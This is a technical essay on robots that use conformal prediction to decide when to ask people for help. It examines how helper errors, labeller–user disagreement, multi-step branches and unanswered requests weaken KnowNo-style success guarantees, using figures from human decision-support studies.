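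Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models on deciding whether to ask for help. Four of them provided usable data on what happens after a question. Without help, these four diagnosed the cause no better than always guessing the most common one, which is right in 31% to 40% of episodes. When they asked, they were right in 70% to 81%, close to the scripted helper's reliability of 80%. None of the models sensibly adjusted how often it asked when the cost of a question changed. Qwen2.5-VL asked in every episode at every cost, while Llama 3.2 asked in only 19% to 29%, even when the cost was low. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on accuracy measured beforehand and on stated costs, because the models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right.

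Readings from the robot's force sensors also lower the help rate, without relying on anyone's answer. When an object slipped from the gripper, a classifier using these readings identified the cause in 99% of cases, compared with 55% for the best classifier using camera images. Four of the six models diagnosed these failures better than the guessing program when they received the force readings as ten lines of text.

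The scores of 70% to 81% depend on replies that use the same words as the robot's list of causes. When the scripted replies implied the cause through an observation instead of naming it, two models still scored fairly well, but Qwen2.5-VL fell from 79% to 54% and Cosmos3-Nano from 77% to 48%. One model misinterpreted a reply that only half of the object was visible as meaning that the instruction had used a name the robot did not know. The task failed even though the helper was right, so a misread answer has to count towards w in the success bound. With Cosmos3-Nano's failure rate of 52% after a question, the kitchen robot's bound would fall from 85% to about 50%.

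## How often do people pick the right option from the set they are shown?

The helper error rate w has to be measured in people, but KnowNo's experiments assumed a helper who was always right. The closest human evidence comes from studies of decision support, in which a computer model shortens the list of possible labels for an image or a sentence and a person makes the final choice. Several of these studies build the list with conformal prediction, so their participants chose from the same kind of set that a robot presents when it asks for help. However, none of the participants in the experiments below answered a robot, and they judged facts about pictures and texts, whereas a robot often asks what a person wants.

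### Simulated choosers

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, designed a system that shows an expert a conformal set and accepts only answers from it. They simulated the expert's choices, using the same confusion-matrix rule as Paat and Shen to predict them from unaided answers. In the simulation, the sets cut the expert's errors by about 80%. But nobody in the study saw a conformal set, so the figure depends on whether people choose from a short list as the rule predicts.

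*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two people at opposite extremes of skill. An "expert verifier" picks the true label whenever the set contains it, and a "random guesser" lacks this skill. The expert verifier is equivalent to KnowNo's faithful helper, and its accuracy equals coverage by definition. When the set contains the true label, a guesser who gave every listed option the same chance would be wrong 50% of the time with two options and 80% of the time with five.

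Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, replaced the simulated expert with 2,751 online participants. One of their algorithms used the participants' answers to learn what error share to allow in the sets. People were more accurate with this setting than with the one chosen by the confusion-matrix rule. The rule's predictions of real choices were therefore inaccurate enough to lead to a worse setting, and a designer who used the rule to estimate w could be wrong too.

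### When the right option is listed

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomized trial with three tasks. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds (20 possible labels), chose the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 labels), or classified a name in a Wikipedia sentence as a politician, a company, a sports team and so on (20 labels). For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set and its coverage. Participants shown a set could choose a label outside it. Follow-up tests with another 150 people brought the total to 600 participants and 42,500 answers.

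Conformal sets improved accuracy in all three tasks, compared both with no help and with the fixed lists of three. A success bound, however, depends on how often people pick the right label when it is on the list. Cresswell and colleagues do not report this rate, but a range can be calculated from their figures. In the emotion task, the sets contained the right label 91.8% of the time, and people shown the sets were right 59.1% of the time. If these people were always wrong when the right label was missing, they picked it in 64% of the cases in which it was listed. If they were always right when it was missing, they picked it in only 55%. The error rate w was therefore between 36% and 45%.

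The same reasoning gives a limit for each of the other two tasks. With the photographs, people did better than the model's top guess, which was right 83.3% of the time, so w was below about 18%. With the names, they did worse than the model's 91.1%, so w was above about 7%. These averages include sets with a single label, on which people did best. A robot would have acted alone on those sets, so w is higher on the questions it would have asked.

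In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) set a harder task with 1,000 possible labels. Each of the 599 participants labelled 16 photographs, 12 of them heavily distorted by blur, snow or frost. A quarter of the participants saw a conformal set next to each photograph and could also search the full list of labels.

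The clearest figure for w comes from distorted photographs that were still easy for the model to classify. The conformal sets for these photographs always contained the right label, so every wrong answer was a helper error. People shown these sets answered correctly 79.5% of the time, so w was 20.5%. Accuracy was higher among people who saw only the model's top guess (89.6%) or its top ten guesses with confidence scores (85.7%), although these displays contained the right label no more often than the conformal sets did.

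| Task | Average number of labels in the set | Sets with the right label | Right answers | Right answers when the label was listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in comments (Cresswell and colleagues) | 2.5 | 92% | 59% | 55–64% |
| Easy photographs, distorted (Zhang and colleagues) | 5 or 28 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Hard photographs, undistorted, smaller sets | 8 | 90% | 74% | 71–82% |
| Hard photographs, undistorted, larger sets | 51 | 90% | 53% | 48–59% |
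| Hard photographs, distorted, smaller sets | 30 | 90% | 45% | 39–50% |
| Hard photographs, distorted, larger sets | 91 | 90% | 51% | 46–57% |

The last column is calculated the same way as for the emotion task. (One sentence in the paper gives set sizes of 2.6 and 19.5 for the hard undistorted photographs, but the paper's table lists those sizes for the easy ones.) None of the helpers in these rows comes close to the faithful helper in KnowNo's proof.

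### Longer lists

On the hard undistorted photographs, accuracy fell from 74% with lists of about 8 labels to 53% with lists of about 51. The longer lists may not be the cause, because the model produces them for images that are difficult for it to classify, and those images may also be difficult for people. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, even people who saw no sets did worse on the examples for which the model would have produced larger sets.

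Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez separated the two effects by showing each photograph with an average of 16 different sets of labels. They used 1,200 noisy photographs and 16 labels such as chair, bear and truck, and collected 194,407 answers. Without help, people labelled 76% of the photographs correctly. Extra options did cause errors on this task. When the set contained the right label, people picked it more often from a smaller set, except on the easiest photographs, where they were nearly always right.

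This weakens the case for a higher coverage target, which assumed that w stays the same. In the kitchen example, a target of 95% with an invented help rate of 90% raised the bound from 78% to 86%. If the longer lists doubled w from 0.10 to 0.20, the new bound would be 0.95 − 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.77, slightly below the original 78%.

In a follow-up test on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues kept the coverage the same but increased the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, but the difference could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of more than one point. At any given set size, people were about equally accurate in both versions. The version with larger sets did worse because fewer of its sets held a single label. If the same is true of robot questions, a designer could measure w separately for two, three, four and five options, and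 recalculate the average after changing the threshold. This comparison covers only one task and was not part of the preregistered analysis.

An average w can also hide differences between groups. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), prediction sets usually helped people, but in two of the three tasks they helped noticeably more with some groups in the data than with others. The gains were smaller for two groups on which the model was less accurate. Adjusting the sets to have equal coverage for every group widened the gap, and people's accuracy on these two groups sometimes fell below what they achieved without help. These results suggest that equalizing coverage, the obvious remedy for a robot whose sets always fail the same minority of users, could make helper errors less equal.

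### When the right option is missing

KnowNo's proof assumes that the helper stops the robot if the right option is not in the set. None of these three human experiments measured whether people do this, because participants had to give a label every time and could not stop. The experiments do show whether people choose labels outside the set.

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people chose from the conformal set about as often as it contained the right label. Both figures were 92% in the emotion task. In the photograph task, people chose from the set 95% of the time, and the stated coverage was 94%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying size may help people see when to trust them. But only the overall rates match, and participants could see the coverage on the screen. In the emotion task, they could have chosen a label outside the set 8% of the time, but on questions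 where the set contained the right one.

Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often people choose from a set that lacks the right label. About 90% of the people who saw conformal sets always chose from the set when labelling undistorted photographs. Each person labelled four such photographs, two of them hard, and the set lacked the right label for one in ten of the hard ones. About 19% of people would therefore have seen at least one set without the right label. Even if everyone who chose a label outside the set was among this 19%, nearly half of the 19% still chose a wrong label from the set.

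Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested the closest equivalent to KnowNo's "an option not listed here". In a strict version of their system, participants could choose only from the set, so they always failed when it lacked the right label. A lenient version added an "Other" option that let them choose any of the remaining labels. People were more accurate with the strict version across all useful settings. Adding "Other" caused more errors when the right label was listed than it prevented when the label was missing.

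Both versions used the same images and sets, but only the lenient one allowed rescues. So the lenient version must have scored lower because people did worse on the sets that contained the right label. A permanent "none of these" button on a robot could have the same effect and lower the share of completed tasks.

A designer may still want the button, since a user forced to choose between two wrong bowls might send the metal one to the microwave. The strict version also rules out correct answers that people would have given on their own. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) reuses the 2,751 participants' answers to estimate this kind of harm and examine the trade-off between reducing it and keeping accuracy high. For a robot, the trade-off is between completing more tasks and giving the helper a way to prevent a dangerous mistake.

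### Questions of wish and questions of fact

The error rates above apply to robots only to a limited extent. Participants had to work out the answer from a blurred photograph, but a user who wants the plastic bowl already knows the answer when the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?"

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined, because the set doesn't indicate which of its members are more credible. In their example, a doctor judging a skin condition from a patient's photograph has only a list of possible conditions and must find some strategy for choosing between them. This criticism doesn't apply to the user with the bowls, who needs no such strategy because the planner's confidence in each bowl has no bearing on which one the user wants.

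Hullman and colleagues also object to judging decisions by whether they turn out to be right. The doctor may correctly conclude that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis when the patient has psoriasis, or may follow up on melanoma even though it is less likely, because missing it would be worse. Neither decision shows poor judgement. These answers still count as errors in a success bound, because the task fails however sensible the answer was. For example, a remote operator who doesn't know which bowl the user wants may choose plastic because it can't start a fire, and that choice adds to w whenever the user wanted the metal bowl for something harmless.

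Someone who knows the answer can still misread the question, mix up two objects or press the wrong button. In Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's study, people shown the easiest photographs picked the right label almost every time the set contained it, which suggests that such slips are rare. The researchers sorted the photographs by difficulty using the participants' own answers, which makes the easiest group look better than it is. But each photograph had about 160 answers on average, too many for the sorting to have hidden frequent slips.

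So w is probably small when the helper knows the answer and the options are as easy to tell apart as "chair" and "elephant". But robots often ask about things that are easier to mix up. For example, KnowNo's two-armed robot has to find out which side of the table the user is on, and a user who faces the robot may say "left" and mean the robot's right. The software may also rephrase the options before the user sees them, whereas participants in these experiments read the actual labels. None of the experiments measures how often people misreport what they want for these reasons.

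KnowNo's users could make errors more or less often than the people in these tests. The robot never offers them more than five options, they can look at the counter for as long as they like, and their view isn't blurred. This should make their answers better than those in the table. But unlike a user who is cooking dinner, participants in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues practised on 20 examples, saw the right answer after each response and earned a bonus for accuracy.

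Questions about what the user wants may also avoid a problem that affects questions of fact. Cresswell and colleagues found that people and the model had trouble with the same examples. A robot that asks for help only when its planner is unsure will therefore give the harder cases to a helper who judges facts. A user's knowledge of which drawer they meant does not depend on how unsure the planner is, so w need not be higher on the questions that the robot asks.

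Some robots do ask about facts. The robot simulated by Pathak and Krishna asks a person why its last attempt failed, and the person has to work that out from what they can see. For questions like this, the experiments with photographs are a better guide to how often people pick the right option.

A third-party helper, such as the remote operator of a kitchen robot, has the hardest job because they have to infer what someone else wants, perhaps from a single sentence. This resembles the emotion task, in which participants read a stranger's comment and chose the feeling behind it. The comparison is loose, because the operator would have fewer options and might know the household. But if the operator made errors at the rate seen in that task, between 36% and 45%, the kitchen robot's success bound would fall from 85% to between 55% and 61%. In KnowNo's kitchen experiment, a robot that never asked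 for help planned correctly in 62% of tasks.

In the emotion task, the model's top guess was right 67% of the time, so it would have been better not to ask the participants, who had no information that the model lacked. The user in the kitchen knows which drawer they mean, but the robot cannot tell from the word "drawer" alone. An operator who hears only the same words as the robot cannot tell either.

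The emotion task marked an answer right only if it matched the emotion that earlier annotators had chosen for the comment. Part of the error rate may therefore reflect different readings of the comments rather than mistakes by the participants.

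## What if the helper and the calibration labels disagree?

The same doubt applies to a robot's calibration set. In each calibration scenario, someone marked an option as correct, and conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set will contain the option this person would have marked. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, the label could not differ from what the user wanted. For the simulated table-top tasks, the experimenters first drew a goal, such as "put three blocks in the green bowl", and then worded an instruction to fit it. A labeller hired by a robot company would see only the instruction and have to guess the goal.

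### Coverage of the user's wish

Let d be the share of scenarios in which the labeller and the user would choose different options from the robot's list. If the set contains the labeller's option and the two people agree, it also contains the user's option. The set misses the labeller's option in at most a share ε of scenarios, and the two people disagree in a share d. Even if these cases never overlap,

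P(set contains the user's option) ≥ 1 − ε − d.

With a target of 85% and d = 0.05, the bound falls to 80%. If the user also answers some questions wrongly, the earlier correction is subtracted as well, and the success bound becomes 1 − ε − d − w·h. For the kitchen robot, with w = 0.10 and a help rate of 67% of tasks, the bound is about 73%.

Suppose the company that labelled the scenarios also employs the operators who answer the robot's questions. An operator who thinks like the labellers will choose the option they chose, and the company will record a success rate of 85%, even though users may get what they wanted in only 80% of tasks. A test in which the same people label the scenarios, answer the questions and judge the results cannot detect d.

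The calibration data for *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* show how large d can get. Of the 80 calibration instructions for the task with the cup and the two bins, 19 name the left or the right side without specifying whose. Another asks for "the bin to your right" and has the same label as "the bin on the right side", so the labels follow the robot's point of view. A user who faces the robot and describes the table from their own side would disagree with all 19 labels. For this user, d is 24% and the coverage bound drops from 85% to 61%. The robot would rarely ask, because the model was very confident about most of the clear instructions.

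A designer can estimate d by having the user label some scenarios again. If the user disagrees with 5 labels out of 100, the 95% upper limit for d is about 10%, which leaves a coverage bound of 75%. Calibrating directly on the user's labels is usually better. With 60 scenarios, the threshold is the 52nd smallest score, and average coverage is at least 52/61, or 85.2%, with nothing to subtract for d. Labelling 60 scenarios takes less than a quarter of an hour at the speed of KnowNo's labellers. But coverage varies more from one calibration set to the next, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points instead of 1.8.

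### Careless and deferential labellers

The bound 1 − ε − d is a worst case, and some labelling errors even raise coverage. Look only at the scenarios in which the labeller and the user disagree. Let A be the share of these in which the set contains the user's option, and B the share in which it contains the labeller's. In all other scenarios the two options are the same, so

coverage of the user's option = coverage of the labels + d × (A − B).

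A labeller might know what the user wants but click on a random wrong option in 5% of scenarios. If the sets hold two options on average, in those scenarios they will contain the accidental label a little more than a quarter of the time and the user's option nearly 90% of the time. The difference A − B is then about 0.6, so if label coverage is 85%, coverage of the user's wish is about 88%. Random mistakes usually make coverage of the user's wish higher than label coverage, because a competent planner gives more confidence to the right option than to a randomly chosen wrong one.

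The extra coverage makes the robot ask more questions. Suppose a planner's sets always contain the right option, the coverage target is 95%, and the labels are random mistakes in 10% of scenarios. The sets already contain the 90% of labels that are correct, but must also contain half of the mistaken ones to reach 95%. With five options, this means adding two wrong options to the average set, so the robot would ask people about options that nobody wants.

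A labeller who defers to the planner causes the opposite problem. Ren and colleagues drew their kitchen instructions evenly from seven types, one of which left out a location, as in "Put the Coke in the drawer". Suppose the planner favours the top drawer and the labeller, noticing this, always marks that option, while half the users mean the other drawer. Then d is one fourteenth, or about 7%. When the labeller and the user disagree, the set always contains the labeller's drawer and may never contain the user's, so A − B can reach −1 and coverage can fall to 78%.

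Such labels also make the planner look better than it is. Its confidence in the "correct" option is high in every drawer scenario, so the calibrated robot would not ask about drawers. When an instruction is unclear about the drawer, it would choose the wrong one for half the users. More labels from the same person would repeat the mistake. A designer can reduce this risk by hiding the planner's confidence from the labellers and recording the user's goal before anyone sees the options.

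### Users without a fixed wish

Some instructions have no single correct label even for one user. Suppose "bring me a hot drink" means coffee on 70% of days and tea on 30%. The guarantee can still hold, because each day is a new scenario that includes the user's goal. The designer has to record what the user wanted on each sampled day, and the mix of days has to stay the same.

This case also shows that d can exaggerate the problem. If two people each want coffee on 70% of days, independently of each other, they will want different drinks on 42% of days. Yet a robot calibrated on one of them loses no coverage with the other, because its sets are equally likely to contain either person's choice. Coverage depends on how often people want each option in each kind of scenario, not on whether the labeller and the user agree on a given day.

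Taking a majority vote makes the problem worse. If the designer asks the user on ten days and keeps the most common answer, the label will nearly always be coffee, which is wrong on 30% of days. Using the answer from one randomly chosen day for each example keeps the labels in the right proportions. Similarly, a majority vote among a group of people removes the minority's wishes from the calibration set. Using one randomly chosen person's answer for each example includes those wishes at the right rate.

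Even with the right proportions, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose this were the robot's only instruction and the target were 85%. If the user wanted coffee on 70% of days, a set with coffee alone would miss the target, so the robot would have to include tea and ask. If the user wanted coffee on 90% of days, coffee alone would be enough, and the robot could bring it every day without asking, including the days when the user wanted tea. If the user's taste changes, whether with the season or because the robot keeps asking, the old calibration no longer applies.

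### When either answer will do

A user may also be happy with more than one option. When a user tells KnowNo's kitchen robot "Bring me a cola", Coke and Pepsi are both acceptable. For a single decision, Ren and colleagues use the acceptable option with the highest confidence as the label. The other acceptable options can pass the cut-off only if the label does, so the set contains an acceptable option exactly when it contains the label. The helper may choose any acceptable option in the set, because there are no later steps.

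In a longer task, the choice among acceptable options affects what comes next. For example, a robot can pick up three blocks in six different orders. The appendix to the KnowNo paper treats these orders as branches of a tree, and calibration follows only one of them. At each step, it takes the acceptable option the planner is most confident in, then continues from the resulting situation. The coverage guarantee applies to situations along this branch.

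A robot that acts alone on an acceptable option always stays on the branch, because its set holds only that option, which must therefore be the acceptable option with the highest confidence. Before anything has gone wrong, only an answer from the helper can take a task off the branch. The proof rules this out by requiring the helper to choose the acceptable option that the planner ranks highest. Ren and colleagues write that in practice they show the options in ranked order and ask the person to take the highest acceptable one.

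Suppose a Coke and a Sprite are on the counter, and the user says, "Bring me a soda and put the other one away." The user will accept either drink, and the other one goes in the top drawer. The cut-off is 0.21, as in the bowl example.

| | Calibrated branch: bring the Coke | Other branch: bring the Sprite |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first step | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Confidence in putting the other can in the top drawer | 0.60 | 0.15 |
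| Confidence in putting the other can in the recycling bin | 0.10 | 0.70 |

On the calibrated branch, both correct actions pass the cut-off, so the task counts as covered. The robot asks which soda to bring, and the user says Sprite. At the next step, only the recycling bin passes, and the robot throws away a full can of Coke without asking. The user's answer was honest and acceptable, but the failure still falls outside the 15% that the guarantee allows for.

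In tasks with several steps, the helper error rate w used in a success bound therefore has to include acceptable answers that the planner did not rank highest. If one answer in ten were like this, the food-sorting robot's success bound would fall from 75% to about 58%, even if every answer was acceptable. The actual loss may be much smaller, because a robot that leaves the calibrated branch can still finish the job, but the proof gives no probability for that.

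Asking a user to follow the ranking is odd, because someone who would accept either drink but prefers Sprite has to say Coke for the guarantee to hold. The user also can't see the ranking when the software turns the options into an ordinary question, as Ren and colleagues do.

A designer can drop this requirement by calibrating on the user's own choices. If the user picked Sprite in a calibration scenario, Sprite becomes the only correct label and the next step starts from there. The guarantee then holds for a user who chooses the same way later. The sets get larger, because a set with only Coke no longer covers a user who would have said Sprite. The designer can also label every branch, which for three blocks means ten decisions per scenario instead of three. The lowest of ten confidences is usually lower than the lowest of three, so the robot asks more often.

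### Putting every acceptable option in the set

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* describes a system called Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS), which changes one part of KnowNo's score calculation. At each step, KnowNo uses the planner's highest confidence in any acceptable option, while UPS uses the lowest. For the first step in the soda example, KnowNo would use 0.50 and UPS 0.35. Under the UPS theorem, the prediction set contains all the acceptable options with probability at least 1 − ε. The aim is for the robot to present all the plausible choices to the user instead of guessing an unstated wish.

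This makes labelling easier, because a labeller who reads "just put the cup away" can mark both bins instead of guessing which one the user means. The coverage bound is still 1 − ε − d, but d is now the share of scenarios in which the user wants something the labeller did not mark. In the drawer example, d falls from 7% to zero if the labeller marks both drawers. The stricter score doesn't help the user who faces the robot, because the labels for those nineteen instructions contain only one bin.

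UPS solves only part of the problem with branches. The user's answer, Coke or Sprite, is now in the set with high probability, but the designer still has to choose one of them during calibration to reach the next step. The paper describes marking all the correct options, executing "the correct action" and recording what the robot sees next, which apparently gives one continuation per scenario. The theorem then applies to new tasks whose steps follow the same distribution as the calibration steps. New tasks would meet this condition if the designer chose between acceptable actions in the same proportions as users do. If the designer always continued with the Coke, a user who says Sprite would still take the robot into situations it was not calibrated for.

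The cup experiment can't test this because no later decision depends on the helper's answer. The robot grasps the cup and then places it, and the choice between the bins comes in the second phase.

The stricter score makes the robot ask more questions when the user has no preference. Half of the 80 calibration instructions for the cup were ambiguous, and the paper treats asking about all of them as ideal. Some of these instructions, such as "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable", leave the choice to the robot. The robot doesn't need to ask in these cases, and KnowNo's score would let it pick a bin by itself.

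The experiments do not measure how many questions this adds, because they test KnowNo's calibration procedure only with the stricter score. As a rough illustration, suppose the coverage target is 85% and half of all tasks are ambiguous. In the ambiguous tasks, the planner has a confidence of 0.52 in one bin and 0.44 in the other. In the other tasks, it is nearly certain.

| What the labels record in ambiguous tasks | Score | Cut-off | Share of all tasks with a question |
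|---|---|---|---|
| Both bins are acceptable | KnowNo | 0.52 | 0% |
| Both bins are acceptable | UPS | 0.44 | 50% |
| The one bin each user wanted, half the time the less likely one | Either | 0.44 | 50% |

In the last row, the less likely bin is the right one in a quarter of all tasks. That exceeds the tolerated 15%, so KnowNo's calibration has to include that bin too. The extra questions therefore come from tasks whose options are labelled as interchangeable. These questions waste the user's time if the options really are interchangeable, but prevent mistakes if the labeller only assumed they were.

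The stricter score does not protect every ambiguous instruction either. If such instructions made up only 10% of tasks, the robot could reach its coverage target without ever putting both bins in the set, because the target allows misses on 15% of tasks.

A lower cut-off can also make the robot ask about clear instructions. The appendix to *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* reports this for several methods that read confidence from the model's token probabilities. Covering the ambiguous cases lowered the cut-off, and the robot then asked more often in clear ones. UPS counters this by first having the model list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then scoring the options under each. This gave both valid options a confidence of at least 0.3 in nearly all the ambiguous calibration scenarios. In tests before any retraining, UPS asked for help unnecessarily in 1 of 20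 clear cup tasks and 2 of 20 clear tasks in a simulation where the robot places a nut on a peg.

Including all acceptable options does not make the robot able to carry them out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* gives these success rates for ambiguous instructions, with 20 trials per figure and a coverage target of 85%:

| Task | After clarification | After clarification and retraining |
|---|---|---|
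| Nut on a peg (simulated) | 55% | 65% |
| Cup into a bin | 65% | 80% |
| Block into a hole | 55% | 70% |

Part of the shortfall comes from movements the robot had not learned well enough, which the retraining addresses. The figures don't measure disagreement over labels, because each instruction has a fixed intent and the test instructions for the cup come from the same list as the calibration instructions.

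### Calibrating to one person on purpose

Some robots are meant to agree with one particular person. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) build a warning system for a drone from one person's judgement of what looks unsafe. They note that safety can be subjective, since people differ in how fast they will let a drone fly near them. If "unsafe" means whatever this person would have stopped, the person's labels are correct by definition.

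The person watches simulated drone flights and stops any that become unsafe. The system stores the drone's state at each stop. It computes the distance from each stored state to the nearest other one, sorts these distances and picks the kth as the threshold, using the same formula for k as KnowNo. In use, the system raises an alarm when the drone comes within this distance of any stored state. Feldman and colleagues prove that the alarm misses at most a share ε of the flights that the person would have stopped. The method needs no separate calibration set, so 25 stopped flights are enough for any ε down to 1/26, or about 4%.

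In an experiment with camera images, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed unlikely to pass through it. The system missed a flight if it gave no alarm on one that this researcher had stopped. Over 20 random splits of the flights, the average miss rate stayed below ε for every way of encoding the images. With ε = 0.10, the theorem limits misses to about 2% of all flights, because the researcher stopped only 22.5% of them. A more nervous observer would have stopped other flights, or the same ones earlier, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover that observer's judgments.

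Feldman and colleagues also propose a test for two labellers. The designer builds a separate alarm region from each person's stops and checks whether each region contains about a fraction 1 − ε of the other person's stops. If so, the designer can pool the data. If not, each person can keep their own region, or the system can raise an alarm in either region, which satisfies both people but causes more false alarms.

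They did not try this with two people, but their simulation of drones flying among pillars is suggestive. The drones started on either side of a room and crashed into different pillars depending on the side. With ε = 0.05, the miss rate stayed near 5% for any mix of starting sides in the test, as long as at least a quarter of the training flights had started on each side. When one side was missing from the training data, the miss rate rose steeply as more test flights started there. If differences between people's standards have a similar effect, a modest share of labels from each member of a household may be enough, while leaving someone out could raise the miss rate considerably.

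The general bound for such shifts is much more pessimistic. It uses the total variation distance t, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. Feldman and colleagues subtract up to 2t − t² from coverage. (Their printed inequality points the wrong way, but the text makes the meaning clear.) A shorter argument shows that coverage falls by at most t. The alarm region is fixed before the new flight begins, so changing the conditions changes the probability of being in that region by at most t. The bound 1 − ε − d follows from the same argument, because t is at most d, the share of cases in which two people disagree.

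A robot that asks questions can do the equivalent of the either-region alarm by using the lower of two people's cut-offs. Suppose two people share a kitchen, and calibrating on their separate labels gives a cut-off of 0.21 for the first and 0.12 for the second. Both prediction sets come from the same list of confidences, so the set for 0.12 contains everything in the set for 0.21. A robot that always uses 0.12 therefore keeps the coverage guarantee for both people, but it asks the first person some questions that it wouldn't ask if it used their own cut-off.

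## What does the bound mean when nobody answers in time?

Even a robot calibrated for everyone in the household may ask a question when nobody is there to answer. Ren and colleagues set no time limit for the answer, so their robot keeps waiting. The task has not failed, because the robot has taken no wrong action and nobody has halted it, but it has not succeeded either. Their proposition gives a completion rate of 85% but no time by which the tasks will be complete.

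Counting only the tasks that have ended can make a robot look better than it is. Suppose that coverage in the kitchen is exactly 85%, that the robot does 33 of 100 tasks alone and gets them all right, and that one question in five never gets an answer. The robot then completes about 75 tasks, and about 13 stay open. A company that counts this way would report a success rate of 86%, slightly above the target.

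### Success by a deadline

A designer can avoid this by counting a task as completed only if the robot finishes it before a deadline. Let u be the unanswered share, the share of the robot's requests that get no usable answer in time. In a task with one decision and a helper whose answers are always correct, the robot can miss the deadline because the set lacks the correct option or because it asks and hears nothing. If h is again the share of tasks in which it asks, then

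P(task completed by the deadline) ≥ 1 − ε − u·h.

For the kitchen robot with u = 0.20, this gives a bound of 0.85 − 0.20 × 0.67 = 0.716. If the helper also gets 10% of the answered questions wrong, the bound falls to about 66%. In longer tasks, the expected number of questions replaces h. The food-sorting robot asks an estimated 1.74 questions per trial, so its bound would drop from 75% to 40% from unanswered questions alone.

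### How long help takes to arrive

The share of requests that go unanswered depends on the deadline, so a designer needs to know how long people take to respond. *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) reports waiting times for CoBot, a robot that carries messages and objects around an office building at Carnegie Mellon University. CoBot has no arms, so somebody has to press the lift buttons for it. In an early trial with 66 tasks on more than one floor, it waited an average of one minute for help.

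This was surprisingly quick, given that people used the lift only once every five minutes on one floor and once every ten on another. Rosenthal and Veloso found that people had often been following the robot out of interest. After the novelty wore off, CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds at the lift before leaving to look for someone in an office. Since the robot now gave up after a set time, that average probably understates how long a helper would have taken to appear.

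As a rough illustration, suppose helpers arrive at random and independently of each other, with an average wait of m minutes. The chance that nobody comes within T minutes is e^(−T/m). The next table applies the lift's waiting times to the kitchen robot.

| Average wait for a helper | Unanswered after 3 minutes | Kitchen robot's bound | Deadline needed for u = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (CoBot as a novelty) | 5% | 82% | 1.6 minutes |
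| 5 minutes (busier floor) | 55% | 48% | 8 minutes |
| 10 minutes (quieter floor) | 74% | 35% | 16 minutes |

A designer who measured u only in the first weeks could therefore promise far too much.

People who are present may also decline or ignore a request. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) put 140 online participants in a virtual office. Each played an IT administrator servicing computers, often under time pressure, while a mail robot sometimes asked to be led to a room. Participants led the robot to the right room in 29% of 1,260 requests, clicked "Can't Help" in 21% and ignored the robot in 45%. In another 4%, they helped inaccurately or by mistake. If people declined or ignored two-thirds of the kitchen robot's requests, its bound would be about 40%.

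These participants and the people at CoBot's lift were bystanders. A user who has just asked for lunch has more reason to answer and is probably still in the room, so u should be much lower for a question asked right after the instruction. By the third question of a long task, the user may have left. Neither study measures u in these cases.

### What the robot can do after the deadline

The table compares what a designer can promise about the kitchen robot when u = 0.20 and every answer that arrives is correct. A wrong action here is one the robot carries out, so leaving a task undone does not count.

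| When no answer comes, the robot | Completed in time, at least | Wrong actions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| keeps waiting | 71.6% | 15% |
| stops | 71.6% | 15% |
| carries out its top-scored option | 71.6% (estimate: 77%) | 28.4% |
| asks a second person, who answers 80% of these questions in time | 82.3% | 15% |
| does another part of the task | 71.6% | 28.4%, unless the calibration covers the switch |

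The figures are the same whether the robot waits for an answer or stops, but a waiting robot can still finish late if somebody comes back. While it waits, it can't do other work, and the answer may come after the user has eaten something else.

If the robot stops when nobody answers, the limit on wrong actions stays at ε, however often that happens. But stopping can be harmful. A robot that stops with a pan on a hot stove, for example, may cause a fire. The designer can't tell from labels for correct actions where in a task the robot can safely stop.

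### Acting on the best guess

The robot could also carry out the option it is most confident in. We can estimate how often this would work from the KnowNo results. In the kitchen, KnowNo acted alone in 33% of tasks and asked for help in the other 67%, while a robot that never asked planned correctly in 62% of all tasks. When KnowNo acts alone, its prediction set holds only the top-scored option, so both robots do the same thing. If that option was right every time KnowNo acted alone, those tasks account for 33 of the 62 percentage points. The other 29 come from the 67% of tasks in which KnowNo asked, so the top option was right in about 43% of those.

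This is the lowest share compatible with the figures, because each mistake on a task without a question means one more correct guess on the tasks with a question. If all of KnowNo's failed plans (13%) came from tasks without a question, the share would be 63%.

With u = 0.20, the robot would have to guess in 13.4 of every 100 tasks. If 43% of its guesses were right, it would guess correctly in 5.8 of those tasks, raising the success rate from 71.6% to about 77%. It would also take a wrong action in the other 7.6, which it would avoid by stopping.

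A designer can measure how often the guesses are right without any helper, by checking the top option in labelled scenarios where the robot would have asked. Of 400 new scenarios, about 268 would lead to a question. If the top option were right in 43% of these, the 95% lower confidence limit would be about 38%, and the success bound would still be close to 77%. But this method works only if silence is unrelated to whether the guess is right. The top option is wrong in 57% of the tasks with a question, so the 20% that go unanswered could all be among them. In that case, guessing would complete no extra tasks and would cause 13.4 wrong actions per 100 tasks.

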